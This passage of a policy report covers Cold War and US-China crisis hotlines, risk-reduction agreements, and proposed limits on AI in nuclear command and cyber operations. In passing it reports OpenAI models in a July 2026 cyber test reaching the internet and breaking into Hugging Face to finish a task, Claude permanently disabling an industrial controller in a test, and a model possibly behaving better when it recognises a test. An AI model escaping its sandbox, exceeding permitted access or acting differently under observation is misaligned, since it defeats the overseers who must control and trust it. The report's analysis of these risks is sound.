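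Until then, the inconsistency of the models' advice is a more useful warning than the 95% rate of nuclear use, because it does not depend on Payne's scoring or on a model playing president. An officer who asks a model for advice once in a crisis would not know that it might have answered differently a minute later. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but answers that agree might still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on crisis questions, and it most often recommended using nuclear weapons.

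## What earlier hotlines and agreements achieved

Since 1963, rival governments have used hotlines, advance notices and rules of conduct to keep accidents from starting wars. Unlike war games, their record shows how leaders behaved in real crises. Governments have kept some of these agreements even during open fighting and broken others almost immediately.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, relied on ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and could only guess at Soviet intentions, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. Talks about a direct line had stalled before the crisis, but the two governments agreed on one soon afterward, and it opened on 30 August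 1963.

The hotline was a teletype, a machine that sends typed text, rather than the red telephone shown in films. Its planners feared that leaders speaking live might lose their tempers, decide too quickly or be mistranslated. Operators tested the line every hour. The Americans often sent baseball scores and the Soviets sent passages from Russian classics, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

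Washington first used the Moscow-Washington hotline to report Kennedy's assassination, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The line was first used in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and Egypt, Syria and Jordan. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the 20 messages sent that week. The line worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the attack, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt. Without that message, American military movements around the ship could have looked like intervention in the war.

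Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis eased, partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American decisions. They also found that the hotline was faster than other diplomatic contacts. A KGB officer had orders to sound out an American official about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the two met too late for the answer to matter. Neither side had used the line for more than three weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting.

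Later leaders sometimes used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he had used it to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concludes that a hotline can calm or inflame a crisis, depending on what leaders send through it.

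### A duty to report interference with warning systems

The Cold War agreement closest to the danger of AI in nuclear command is the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which American and Soviet negotiators drafted alongside their talks on limiting nuclear arsenals. The September 1971 agreement has no end date and requires each government to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", but only when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The governments are to use the hotline for urgent notices.

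The agreement requires a government that notices interference with its warning system to notify the other, though it may not know who caused the interference. It does not forbid the interference itself. An American president whose satellite links had failed would therefore have to tell Moscow, the possible culprit, that American warning was impaired. Moscow would have a chance to explain before Washington acted, but an attacker could also learn from the call that the attack had worked.

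Little public evidence shows how well the two governments have kept this promise. The Soviet Union kept its 1983 false alarm secret for years, which suggests that it never told Washington. Soviet officials could have argued that they didn't have to, because Petrov quickly dismissed the warning and no risk of war arose. A government that judges for itself whether a risk existed can nearly always find a reason to stay silent. China has never been a party to the agreement.

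### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at close range. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past American ships in the Norwegian Sea. The Soviet government ignored American requests for talks that year but proposed talks itself in 1971, once relations had improved. The heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

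The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for behaviour that a captain can see, such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and provides signals for ships to show what they are about to do. It does not limit the size of either fleet. Officers from both navies meet every year to review the previous year's incidents. *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (Bahney, Reiber and colleagues, 2021) reports that dangerous incidents had "declined markedly" by the mid-1980s, but gives no figures.

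Better relations helped produce the agreement but do not fully explain its success, because the decline in incidents lasted into the early 1980s, when relations were very poor. The rules did not stop every deliberate act. In February 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters. The yearly meetings let the navies discuss such cases without involving their national leaders.

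Bahney and colleagues think the agreement is a poor model for cyberspace. Navies meet on the high seas, which belong to no country, but every computer network is on some country's territory. They also argue that two hackers who run into each other inside a network are unlikely to cause the serious damage that colliding ships can. AI agents have weakened the second objection, since Claude accidentally and permanently disabled an industrial controller in Forescout's test. The first remains strong, because a rule for behaving safely inside another country's network would seem to accept that the intruder has a right to be there.

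### Offices that exchange notices every day

The hotline suits presidents but is clumsy for routine notices. In September 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that exchange written messages around the clock. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, as reproduced by the Conference on Disarmament, gives the aim as avoiding nuclear war resulting from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Since 1988 each government has had to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

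The centres took on more work over time. World Politics Review's *Building Confidence in the Cyber Domain* reported that they exchanged information for more than a dozen treaties. Under New START alone they handled more than 25,000 messages in twelve years, or about six a day. Russia suspended that treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending notices under it, but said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

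On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russian officials said the centre in Moscow had sent an automatic notice half an hour earlier, even though the 1988 agreement did not cover a missile of that range. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief warning through nuclear risk reduction channels. This is some of the best evidence for any confidence-building measure, because the message got through while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. American officers might have identified the launch correctly without the notice, but it left them less to guess.

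A launch notice can still fail to reach the people who need it within the government that receives it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket off Norway and reported a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin's officers activated the briefcase from which he could have authorised a nuclear strike, then saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

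### The yearly lists of India and Pakistan

In the mid-1980s Pakistani leaders feared that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 31 December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and other sites that hold nuclear material. On 1 January each year, the governments exchange lists of these sites and their locations.

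Every year since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites they agreed not to attack, including after their war in Kargil in 1999 and their military standoff in 2002. In May 2025 India struck deep inside Pakistan, a rare case of conventional conflict between nuclear powers, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The two governments exchanged lists again less than eight months later, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site.

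The promise not to attack nuclear plants is probably easy to keep, because fallout from a damaged reactor could drift back over the attacker's own territory and any strike would risk nuclear retaliation. Nobody checks the lists that the two governments exchange, and each reportedly suspected the other of leaving an enrichment plant off the first one. The exchange is therefore better evidence that a small routine can continue between hostile governments than that the promise restrained either of them.

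The agreement is also narrow in scope, protecting nuclear materials but not clearly covering command posts, such as those near the Pakistani air base that India struck in 2025. A cyberattack that damaged a listed reactor would violate it, but spying on the reactor's computers would not.

### Promises about hacking

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the older arrangements to cyber incidents. Technical teams in the two countries would share information about malicious software. Either government could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask about a suspicious intrusion, and a new telephone line linked the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior Russian security official. Attribution is rarely a problem with missile notices, but interface's *Cyber Confidence Building Measures* lists it among the factors that make cyber incidents more likely to escalate.

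Obama used the centres' link in autumn 2016, while Russian hackers were interfering in the American presidential election. According to *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018), he told Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace, but the effect of this warning was uncertain. American officials later said that Russians had broken into a few state election systems, but it is not known whether this happened before or after the warning. The link could not settle what had happened, because Moscow denied interfering.

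In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in 2014 and was considering sanctions. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may have contributed to it. The figures would also have fallen if the hackers had become better at hiding.

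According to US officials, the improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was breaking the agreement. A month later US prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges. The threat of sanctions and the agreement together probably reduced commercial theft for a few years. The agreement never covered ordinary espionage or pre-positioning, so a campaign like Volt Typhoon would not breach it.

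The main rule on infrastructure is a voluntary norm agreed in 2015 by a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Under it, no state should conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, the same day that Russian hackers cut power to part of Ukraine, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

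Other serious breaches followed. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled computers at ports, hospitals and companies around the world. Russia denied responsibility. In February 2022 hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, and Western governments again blamed Moscow. UN members have nonetheless reaffirmed the norm, which gives victims agreed language for condemning an attack. Its wording leaves a gap for pre-positioning, because a hacker who enters a water company's network and waits has not yet damaged anything. China and the United States accuse each other of pre-positioning.

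To support the norms, UN members later set up a directory of diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. It opened in May 2024, and more than a hundred states have joined. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts work, but no government has to answer a real enquiry. In July 2025 UN members agreed to make their talks on cyber security permanent from 2026, in a forum called the Global Mechanism. It decides by consensus, so a state accused of an attack can block any joint finding against it.

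### Calls that China did not answer

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing said it was for weather research. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a special crisis line, but Wei refused the call. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Washington had also reduced contact by postponing its secretary of state's visit to Beijing.

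To use the hotline, one capital requests a joint call, and the other has 48 hours or more to answer. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When an American raised anything sensitive, he said, they promised to reply once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen".

The refusal fitted a long pattern. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, recall that President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, senior American defence officials could not reach their Chinese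 counterparts.

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and her co-author attribute much of this to how the Chinese system makes decisions. Information flows down more easily than up, and a junior official who spoke to a foreign government might face charges of foreign influence. Officials therefore don't want to talk to Washington until the top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations with Chinese participants and advises American leaders not to treat early silence as a hostile act. That advice is sensible if leaders have days to wait, but it is hard to follow when a warning network has just failed.

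Chinese leaders may also not want to answer. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing sees hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for American forces to operate near China when Beijing wants them to leave. What followed a 2014 memorandum on safe behaviour between the two militaries fits this view. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The memorandum's rules were much like those that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships, but they did not produce the same restraint, probably because China objects to the flights themselves.

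China did answer the defence line in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to reassure his counterpart that no attack was coming. The Pentagon had learned through unofficial contacts that Chinese officials feared President Trump might start a military crisis before the election. The contrast with 2023, when China refused a call about the balloon, suggests that Beijing takes a call more readily when it wants reassurance than when it expects a complaint. Chinese leaders might want to hear from Washington quickly if an American AI agent damaged a Chinese command server, but they might be less willing to answer if a Chinese agent damaged an American one.

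China also seems better at sending notices that its leaders can approve beforehand. In September 2024, it gave the United States some advance warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. Officials can spend weeks preparing such a notice because a test, unlike an accident, is planned.

### What went with success

The table compares seven of these measures. "Trigger" means the event that tells officials when to use the measure or apply its rules.

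| Measure | Trigger | Staff and routine | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | Leaders decide | Operators on duty; hourly tests | Explained the Liberty attack; also carried threats |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres that crews can see | Yearly navy meetings | Fewer incidents |
| Missile launch notices, 1988 | A planned launch | Offices staffed around the clock | Still in use during the Ukraine war |
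| India-Pakistan lists, 1988 | A fixed date | Yearly exchange | Kept up through crises |
| US-Russia cyber links, 2013 | A suspicious incident, left undefined | Existing nuclear centres | One well-known use, with unclear effect |
| US-China commercial hacking agreement, 2015 | Theft that the victim may not notice | Ministerial talks that soon lapsed | Less theft for a time, then renewed charges |
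| US-China defence line, 2008 | Either side asks for a call | Staff who need leaders' approval | Often failed in crises |

The more successful measures covered events that were hard to dispute, such as a scheduled launch or a ship visibly on a collision course. Officials also used these measures when nothing was wrong, so a message alone did not seem like an alarm. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar conclusion from the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. Even those talks stopped after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and did not resume until 2024.

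Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, argues instead that the two countries need to build trust first and should reserve the hotline for true emergencies. Experience with the Soviet hotline only partly supports this. Leaders rarely used it, but its operators exchanged messages every hour, and the two governments deeply distrusted each other when they set it up.

Mutual vulnerability also gave American and Soviet leaders a reason to avoid an accidental war after the Cuban missile crisis, since each side knew that the other could destroy it. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that China's weaker military position prevents it from being as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. A larger Chinese arsenal might make openness easier, although Washington would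 also have to accept that it could not escape Chinese retaliation.

These comparisons involve only a few cases, and the conditions tend to occur together. Governments that already wanted to avoid war were more likely to staff an office and answer its messages, so the measure may get credit for their caution. Diplomats quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* partly credit crisis lines for the absence of a nuclear confrontation in the Cold War. That may be right, but the peaceful outcomes are weak evidence for it. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of a superpower using the hotline during the Cold War. Even without the hotline, if each episode had a 5% chance of leading to war, there would be about a 57% chance that all 11 ended without one.

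Better evidence comes from what happened during crises. The Liberty messages gave Kosygin new information, and he acted on it. The delay in answering the call over the Belgrade bombing did not lead to war either, so it cannot be assumed that answering a call averts disaster or that failing to answer causes it.

### How far the Cold War carries over to AI

Lonergan argues that Cold War experience can be of some use in understanding AI, but that the politics and the technology are both different. In an earlier article, published under the name Erica Borghard, she and Shawn Lonergan explain why the technology matters. They compared cyber measures with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to announce large military exercises near their borders at least 21 days ahead and could invite rivals to watch. Later agreements lowered the threshold from 25,000 troops to 9,000 and extended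 the notice to 42 days.

Tanks remain dangerous after a rival has seen them, but a hacking tool may become useless once a rival learns which flaw it exploits. That is why Borghard and Lonergan found no measures for announcing or observing cyber exercises among those agreed by the UN experts and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They were more hopeful about information sharing and crisis contacts, which reveal less.

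Military AI agents raise the same problem. A government could report that an agent had gone astray without handing over its code, but naming the network it had entered would reveal an intrusion. By contrast, a Soviet captain who apologised for a near miss revealed nothing about his ship that the Americans had not already seen.

Another difference is that private companies run most computer networks, whereas the superpowers owned the missiles and ships covered by their agreements. Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber measures need to include these companies. AI makes their participation more important, because the company that built an agent's model may have the best record of what the agent did, and a government may have to ask the company for that record before telling a rival anything.

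Some old lessons still apply. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns of "a great deal of hype" about how far military AI could transform deterrence. Leaders in 1967 already faced a crisis that moved faster than their diplomats, and getting a message to the right person early was useful then too. Cold War officials also worried that a rival could use a reassuring message to hide a surprise attack. They responded by giving each other more information, which they could often check against satellite photographs. But a government told that an AI attack was an accident has no comparable photograph to check that claim against.

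## Proposed limits on attacks and on machine decisions

Some experts want the United States and China to agree in advance which attacks they will not make and which decisions they will not leave to a machine, because a government can rarely prove afterwards that an AI attack was an accident. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang each proposed such limits in September 2026, in paired papers in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

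Baptista and Chen report that Sisson wants only people to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the term to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

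### Where Sisson and Jiang differ

Both red lines would stop a machine from starting an attack on a rival's nuclear command, but a president could still order one. Armed forces could accept such a rule more easily than a promise to stay out of core NC3 altogether, which Chinese participants in the Carnegie dialogue favoured.

Sisson's rule concerns who starts an attack, while Jiang's red line concerns what the AI does. If an officer starts an operation and an agent continues it alone, the officer may have satisfied Sisson's rule, but the agent may cross Jiang's red line if it then chooses a command server and disables it.

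Sisson and Jiang also describe protected infrastructure differently. Sisson's term "strategically important" could cover a great deal or very little, depending on who interprets it. A water plant that supplies a bomber base probably has strategic importance, while a small town's plant may have none. Jiang is clearer because he names sectors, but his examples do not include water, despite the attacks of July 2026.

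In May, Jiang (2026) had proposed in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries explore broader commitments not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, whether by hacking them or by poisoning their data. These commitments would apply even if a person ordered the attack.

### No autonomous attack, no attack, no intrusion

A state could promise never to let its AI attack nuclear command autonomously, never to launch any cyberattack on nuclear command, or never to enter nuclear command networks, even to spy.

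A ban on autonomous attack would require states to give up the least. A state would lose some speed and, on a strict reading, the ability to attack networks that its operators cannot reach. The best-protected networks have no connection to the internet, so an agent inside one could not contact headquarters for permission. Stuxnet's makers faced this problem in Iran, so they built the program to recognise its target and act without further instructions. A state would also have to restrain any defensive software that automatically strikes back at the source of an intrusion, because the source might be a server in the rival's command system.

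The victim could almost never prove a breach of this ban, because a disabled server looks the same whether an officer or an agent chose it. Thousands of actions in one night would suggest software, but a person might still have approved the target. The ban would mainly affect the state that adopts it, by giving commanders a reason to use agents that stop and ask for approval. Leaders have their own reason to want this, since a stray agent could start a war they do not want. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts how OpenAI models in a July 2026 cyber test found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to complete the test.

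A ban on all cyberattacks against NC3 would take away one means of carrying out "left of launch", an American strategy that Jiang points to. The strategy aims to stop enemy missiles before they take off, for example by disrupting their electronics or cutting their command links. American planners who want to limit damage in a nuclear war would be reluctant to give up such attacks. The victim of an attack could see the damage, but would have to rule out an ordinary fault or a third party before concluding that the rival had broken the ban. Spying would remain allowed, so foreign software in a command network would not show that the rival intended to break the ban.

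Jiang's May proposal would protect only the AI within NC3, so an attacker who disabled a new AI filter would break the promise, but one who disabled an old radio link would not. Attackers also may not know which components contain AI. Someone could also plant false data in a public or commercial source before a military contractor collects it, without entering a command network. A rule that protected the whole warning system, whatever software it ran, would be easier to follow.

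A ban on intrusion would require states to give up the most, because they would lose intelligence about whether a rival was preparing to launch. Jiang describes trust between China and the United States on cybersecurity as very low. Chinese strategists also distrust "persistent engagement", the American policy of continually confronting hackers, including in foreign networks. They fear that the United States could use these operations to prepare broader attacks on China.

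Yet breaches of this ban would be the easiest to judge. Any foreign government software in the network would break it, so defenders would not have to work out what the software was for. They would still have to find it and establish who put it there. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding each intrusion in any year. A single intrusion would then have a 59% chance of staying hidden for five years, but a state with ten separate intrusions would have only a 35% chance of hiding them all for one year. Fear of discovery would therefore deter states more from a broad campaign than from a single well-hidden intrusion, though a single intrusion may be enough to cause a crisis.

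Washington and Beijing are most likely to accept the ban on autonomous attack, which is also the hardest to check.

### Systems that serve both kinds of war

All these promises require the two sides to know which systems belong to NC3. Jiang acknowledges that NC3 may be widely scattered and include many civilian or dual-use systems. He suggests that the two governments explore how to identify and avoid dual-use systems whose loss could cause a misunderstanding.

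The major powers could exchange lists of protected systems, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear sites. But a full list of command posts and links would help an enemy plan a war, and a state could add ordinary military networks to its list to shield them. A short list of systems that are already public, such as early-warning satellites and their best-known ground stations, would reveal little, but attackers would still have to guess about everything else.

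Protecting an entire sector would avoid some of the guesswork. If all power stations were off limits, an attacker would not need to know which ones supplied a command post. Jiang's protection for energy could work this way, but both armed forces would lose the option of causing a blackout in wartime.

A state can also make the promise easier for its rival to keep by separating its own nuclear and conventional networks. The Pentagon instead plans to integrate them further, which the Arms Control Association considers a risk in itself. Each new connection to nuclear command adds to the targets that China would have to leave alone, and Chinese planners may reasonably object to a rule that restricts them more as the Pentagon integrates its networks.

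### When a person approves the campaign and an agent picks the target

Suppose that, during a war over Taiwan, an American general approves a 48-hour cyber campaign against Chinese military communications without naming individual targets. An AI agent searches the networks, finds a satellite ground station that relays orders to Chinese ships, and disables it. The station also carried missile-warning data, a fact the general did not know and the agent had not detected.

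Whether this broke a promise of human control depends on how that control is defined. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes between people "in the loop", who must approve specific targets before a machine can act, and people "on the loop", who can only step in to stop it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Chinese white paper of November 2025 says people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons must stay under human control to prevent unauthorised actions.

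| Standard | What it requires | Did the general's campaign meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person selects and authorises each specific target | No, because nobody chose the station |
| On the loop | A person can stop the machine | Yes, if an officer was watching and had time to react |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force | Arguable, because the general judged the campaign but not the target |
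| "Ultimate responsibility" | A person answers for the result, and weapons take no unauthorised action | Probably on responsibility; arguable on authorisation |
| Sisson's rule | A person starts the attack | Yes, if the whole campaign counts as one attack; no, if each target counts separately |
| Jiang's red line | AI does not attack nuclear command autonomously | No, if the station counts as part of nuclear command |

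Washington could say that a general had authorised the operation, while Beijing could say that a machine had blinded part of its nuclear warning system, and each could cite a definition in support. The Pentagon's directive would not settle the matter even among Americans, because it does not apply to cyber capabilities.

American and Chinese experts may also have different reasons for wanting human control. The American phrases concern how much judgment people exercise over the use of force. Jiang writes that the nuclear principle is meant to prevent other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control. By that standard, an attack on the ground station by a colonel who had studied it for a week but had no permission would be as unacceptable as an attack by the agent.

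Requiring a person to approve every target would help only if that person had enough time. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in an hour has 12 seconds for each. Su and colleagues fear that automation bias would weaken such checks further. A useful definition would have to specify what the officer must know about a target, how long the review must last, and what the agent must do if it cannot tell whether a system has a nuclear role. Leaving the system alone would be safest, but it would put many legitimate military targets out of reach.

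To address the language problem, the two teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have already compiled parallel lists of definitions, including Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, so that each could understand exactly what the other meant. Jiang wants officials to go further by identifying risky scenarios together and comparing how each side defines and maintains human control. Delegations would probably learn more by judging a case like the general's than by negotiating further over wording.

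### AI in a state's own nuclear forces

Jiang's ban on letting AI decide on nuclear use would extend what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. The harder question is what AI may do before a leader decides. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which includes essays by Chinese experts, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that the two countries should also consider its possible benefits. He suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into individual steps, identifying the risks at each one, and looking for red lines that both sides could accept. Qi Haotian of Peking University explains in the same collection that this is difficult because AI is present at many points in a large system of people and machines, so keeping it out of the launch decision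 is not enough.

Early warning would be a sensible place to start. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China could share an interest in agreements on human involvement there. Such an agreement might require that, before reporting an attack, an officer see sensor data that no model has processed. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The sensor data rule would not require either state to reveal how well its sensors work, and both would benefit if it prevented a false alarm.

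Jiang also wants to ban unmanned vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy such vehicles in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries about a worldwide ban and eventually discuss a treaty. Outsiders could check this limit a little more easily than one on software, because satellites can photograph a large drone, though not its warhead. Russia would be an obstacle, since it has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

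### What a state could show without exposing secrets

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, illustrate the problem of verification with a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI agent will ask permission before an attack. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if they could, inspectors would need to know that the model they had examined was the one in use.

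Cyber operations add their own difficulties. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists heavy classification, problems in signalling intent and a lack of precise definitions among the features of cyber conflict. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends meaningful human control over nuclear decisions but warns that international commitments are hard to verify. Full verification is therefore unlikely, but a state could still offer partial evidence of compliance.

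A state could publish its doctrine, for example a rule that no agent may attack a nuclear command system without the approval of a named official. This would not reveal which networks the state had entered. A rival could not confirm that anyone obeyed the rule, but the state's own officers, lawyers and legislators could cite it when someone proposed to break it.

A state could also describe how it authorises operations, including who must approve an attack and who can stop it, without naming any targets. Governments often keep even this secret. In 2018, for example, President Trump issued a directive that gave the Pentagon more freedom to launch cyber operations, but the directive remained classified.

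Qi suggests that the two countries might eventually share some of their methods for testing military AI. One country could, for instance, show the other how its agent behaves on a practice network that contains a mock nuclear command server. If the agent stopped at the server, observers would learn that its developers could build in such a limit, but not whether the military used the same agent or instructions in real operations. As in the Claude replays, the model might also behave better because it recognised a test.

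Records could help after an accident, if the accused government could prove that it had not forged them. Cryptography offers a way to do this:

1. Before an operation, the state adds a long random number to its written orders and runs both through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint.
2. It gives its rival only the fingerprint, which does not reveal the orders.
3. If an agent later strays into a command network, the state hands over the orders and the random number.
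4. The rival repeats the calculation. If the fingerprints match, the orders existed beforehand and nobody has changed them since.

This would show that an order was old, but not that anyone followed it. A dishonest state could register two contradictory orders, one forbidding attacks on NC3 and one permitting them, and later reveal only the first. An honest state would have to disclose an operation that it might prefer to hide, but a government that feared nuclear retaliation might gladly do so to show that it had not ordered the attack.

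### Who would keep the promises, and who would not be bound

Sceptics say that unverifiable promises restrain only careful states. American officials have some reason to worry about this, because Congress, the courts and the press can expose a broken American promise more easily than anyone in China can expose a Chinese one. However, Jiang writes that Beijing blames growing security threats more on the unilateralism of particular countries than on the technology itself, so each side seems to think it would be the careful one.

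The objection is much stronger against a ban on intrusion than against a ban on autonomous attack. A state that secretly kept spying would gain intelligence that its honest rival lacked, whereas one that secretly let agents attack nuclear command on their own would gain some speed but also risk starting a nuclear war by accident. A government would therefore be sensible to adopt the ban on autonomous attack even if its rival did not. The same is true of the reviews that Jiang recommends, in which each country checks its own nuclear safeguards and shares only what it can discuss openly.

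A promise between the United States and China would not bind Russia. Russia told the UN in 2024 that it opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That objection is partly fair, as the case of the general shows. Russia has since moved closer to the other nuclear powers on the basic principle. It told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Sun would like the United States and China to encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt their principle. Jiang suggests that China talk to Pakistan and that the United States talk to India. These efforts are more likely to produce agreement on human control of nuclear launches than on limits on hacking nuclear weapons.

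Promises between governments do not bind criminals or terrorists. In August 2026 Taiwan reported an unusual AI-assisted cyberattack and said it suspected China-linked hackers. According to Just Security, the Israeli company Dream said the attack used AI agents running on open-source tools. The agents searched government systems, stole data and moved on to the government's technology suppliers. Just Security expects such attacks to become more frequent as freely downloadable models improve. But if Washington and Beijing trusted each other's promises, they might be quicker to suspect a third party when something went wrong, and a third party that wanted them to fight would have to forge more convincing evidence.

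Diplomats may also be unable to negotiate such limits soon. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposed that the two governments set red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argued that this went beyond what the next phase of talks could reasonably achieve. The agreements of September and November 2026 contained no such red lines, which supports that view. CNAS (2026) had recommended in May that the two governments move discussions of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Baptista and Chen report that China's Foreign Ministry already handles AI in its arms control department, but Washington divides the subject among several agencies.

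### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Perry World House argues that how fast armed forces adopt a technology matters more than how fast companies improve it, because new equipment becomes useful only after an organisation has changed its training, doctrine and routines. Diplomats may worry that AI will change faster than they can write rules for it, but an agreement reached now would govern military capabilities that will still be taking shape for years.

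Private companies' role in AI could also help negotiators. Perry World House points out that standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public, so they would be easier to refer to than a classified programme. An agreement might, for example, require military agents to pass a published test for staying within their instructions. The AI Security Institute's experience suggests that such tests are still immature, but negotiators could update them without rewriting the agreement.

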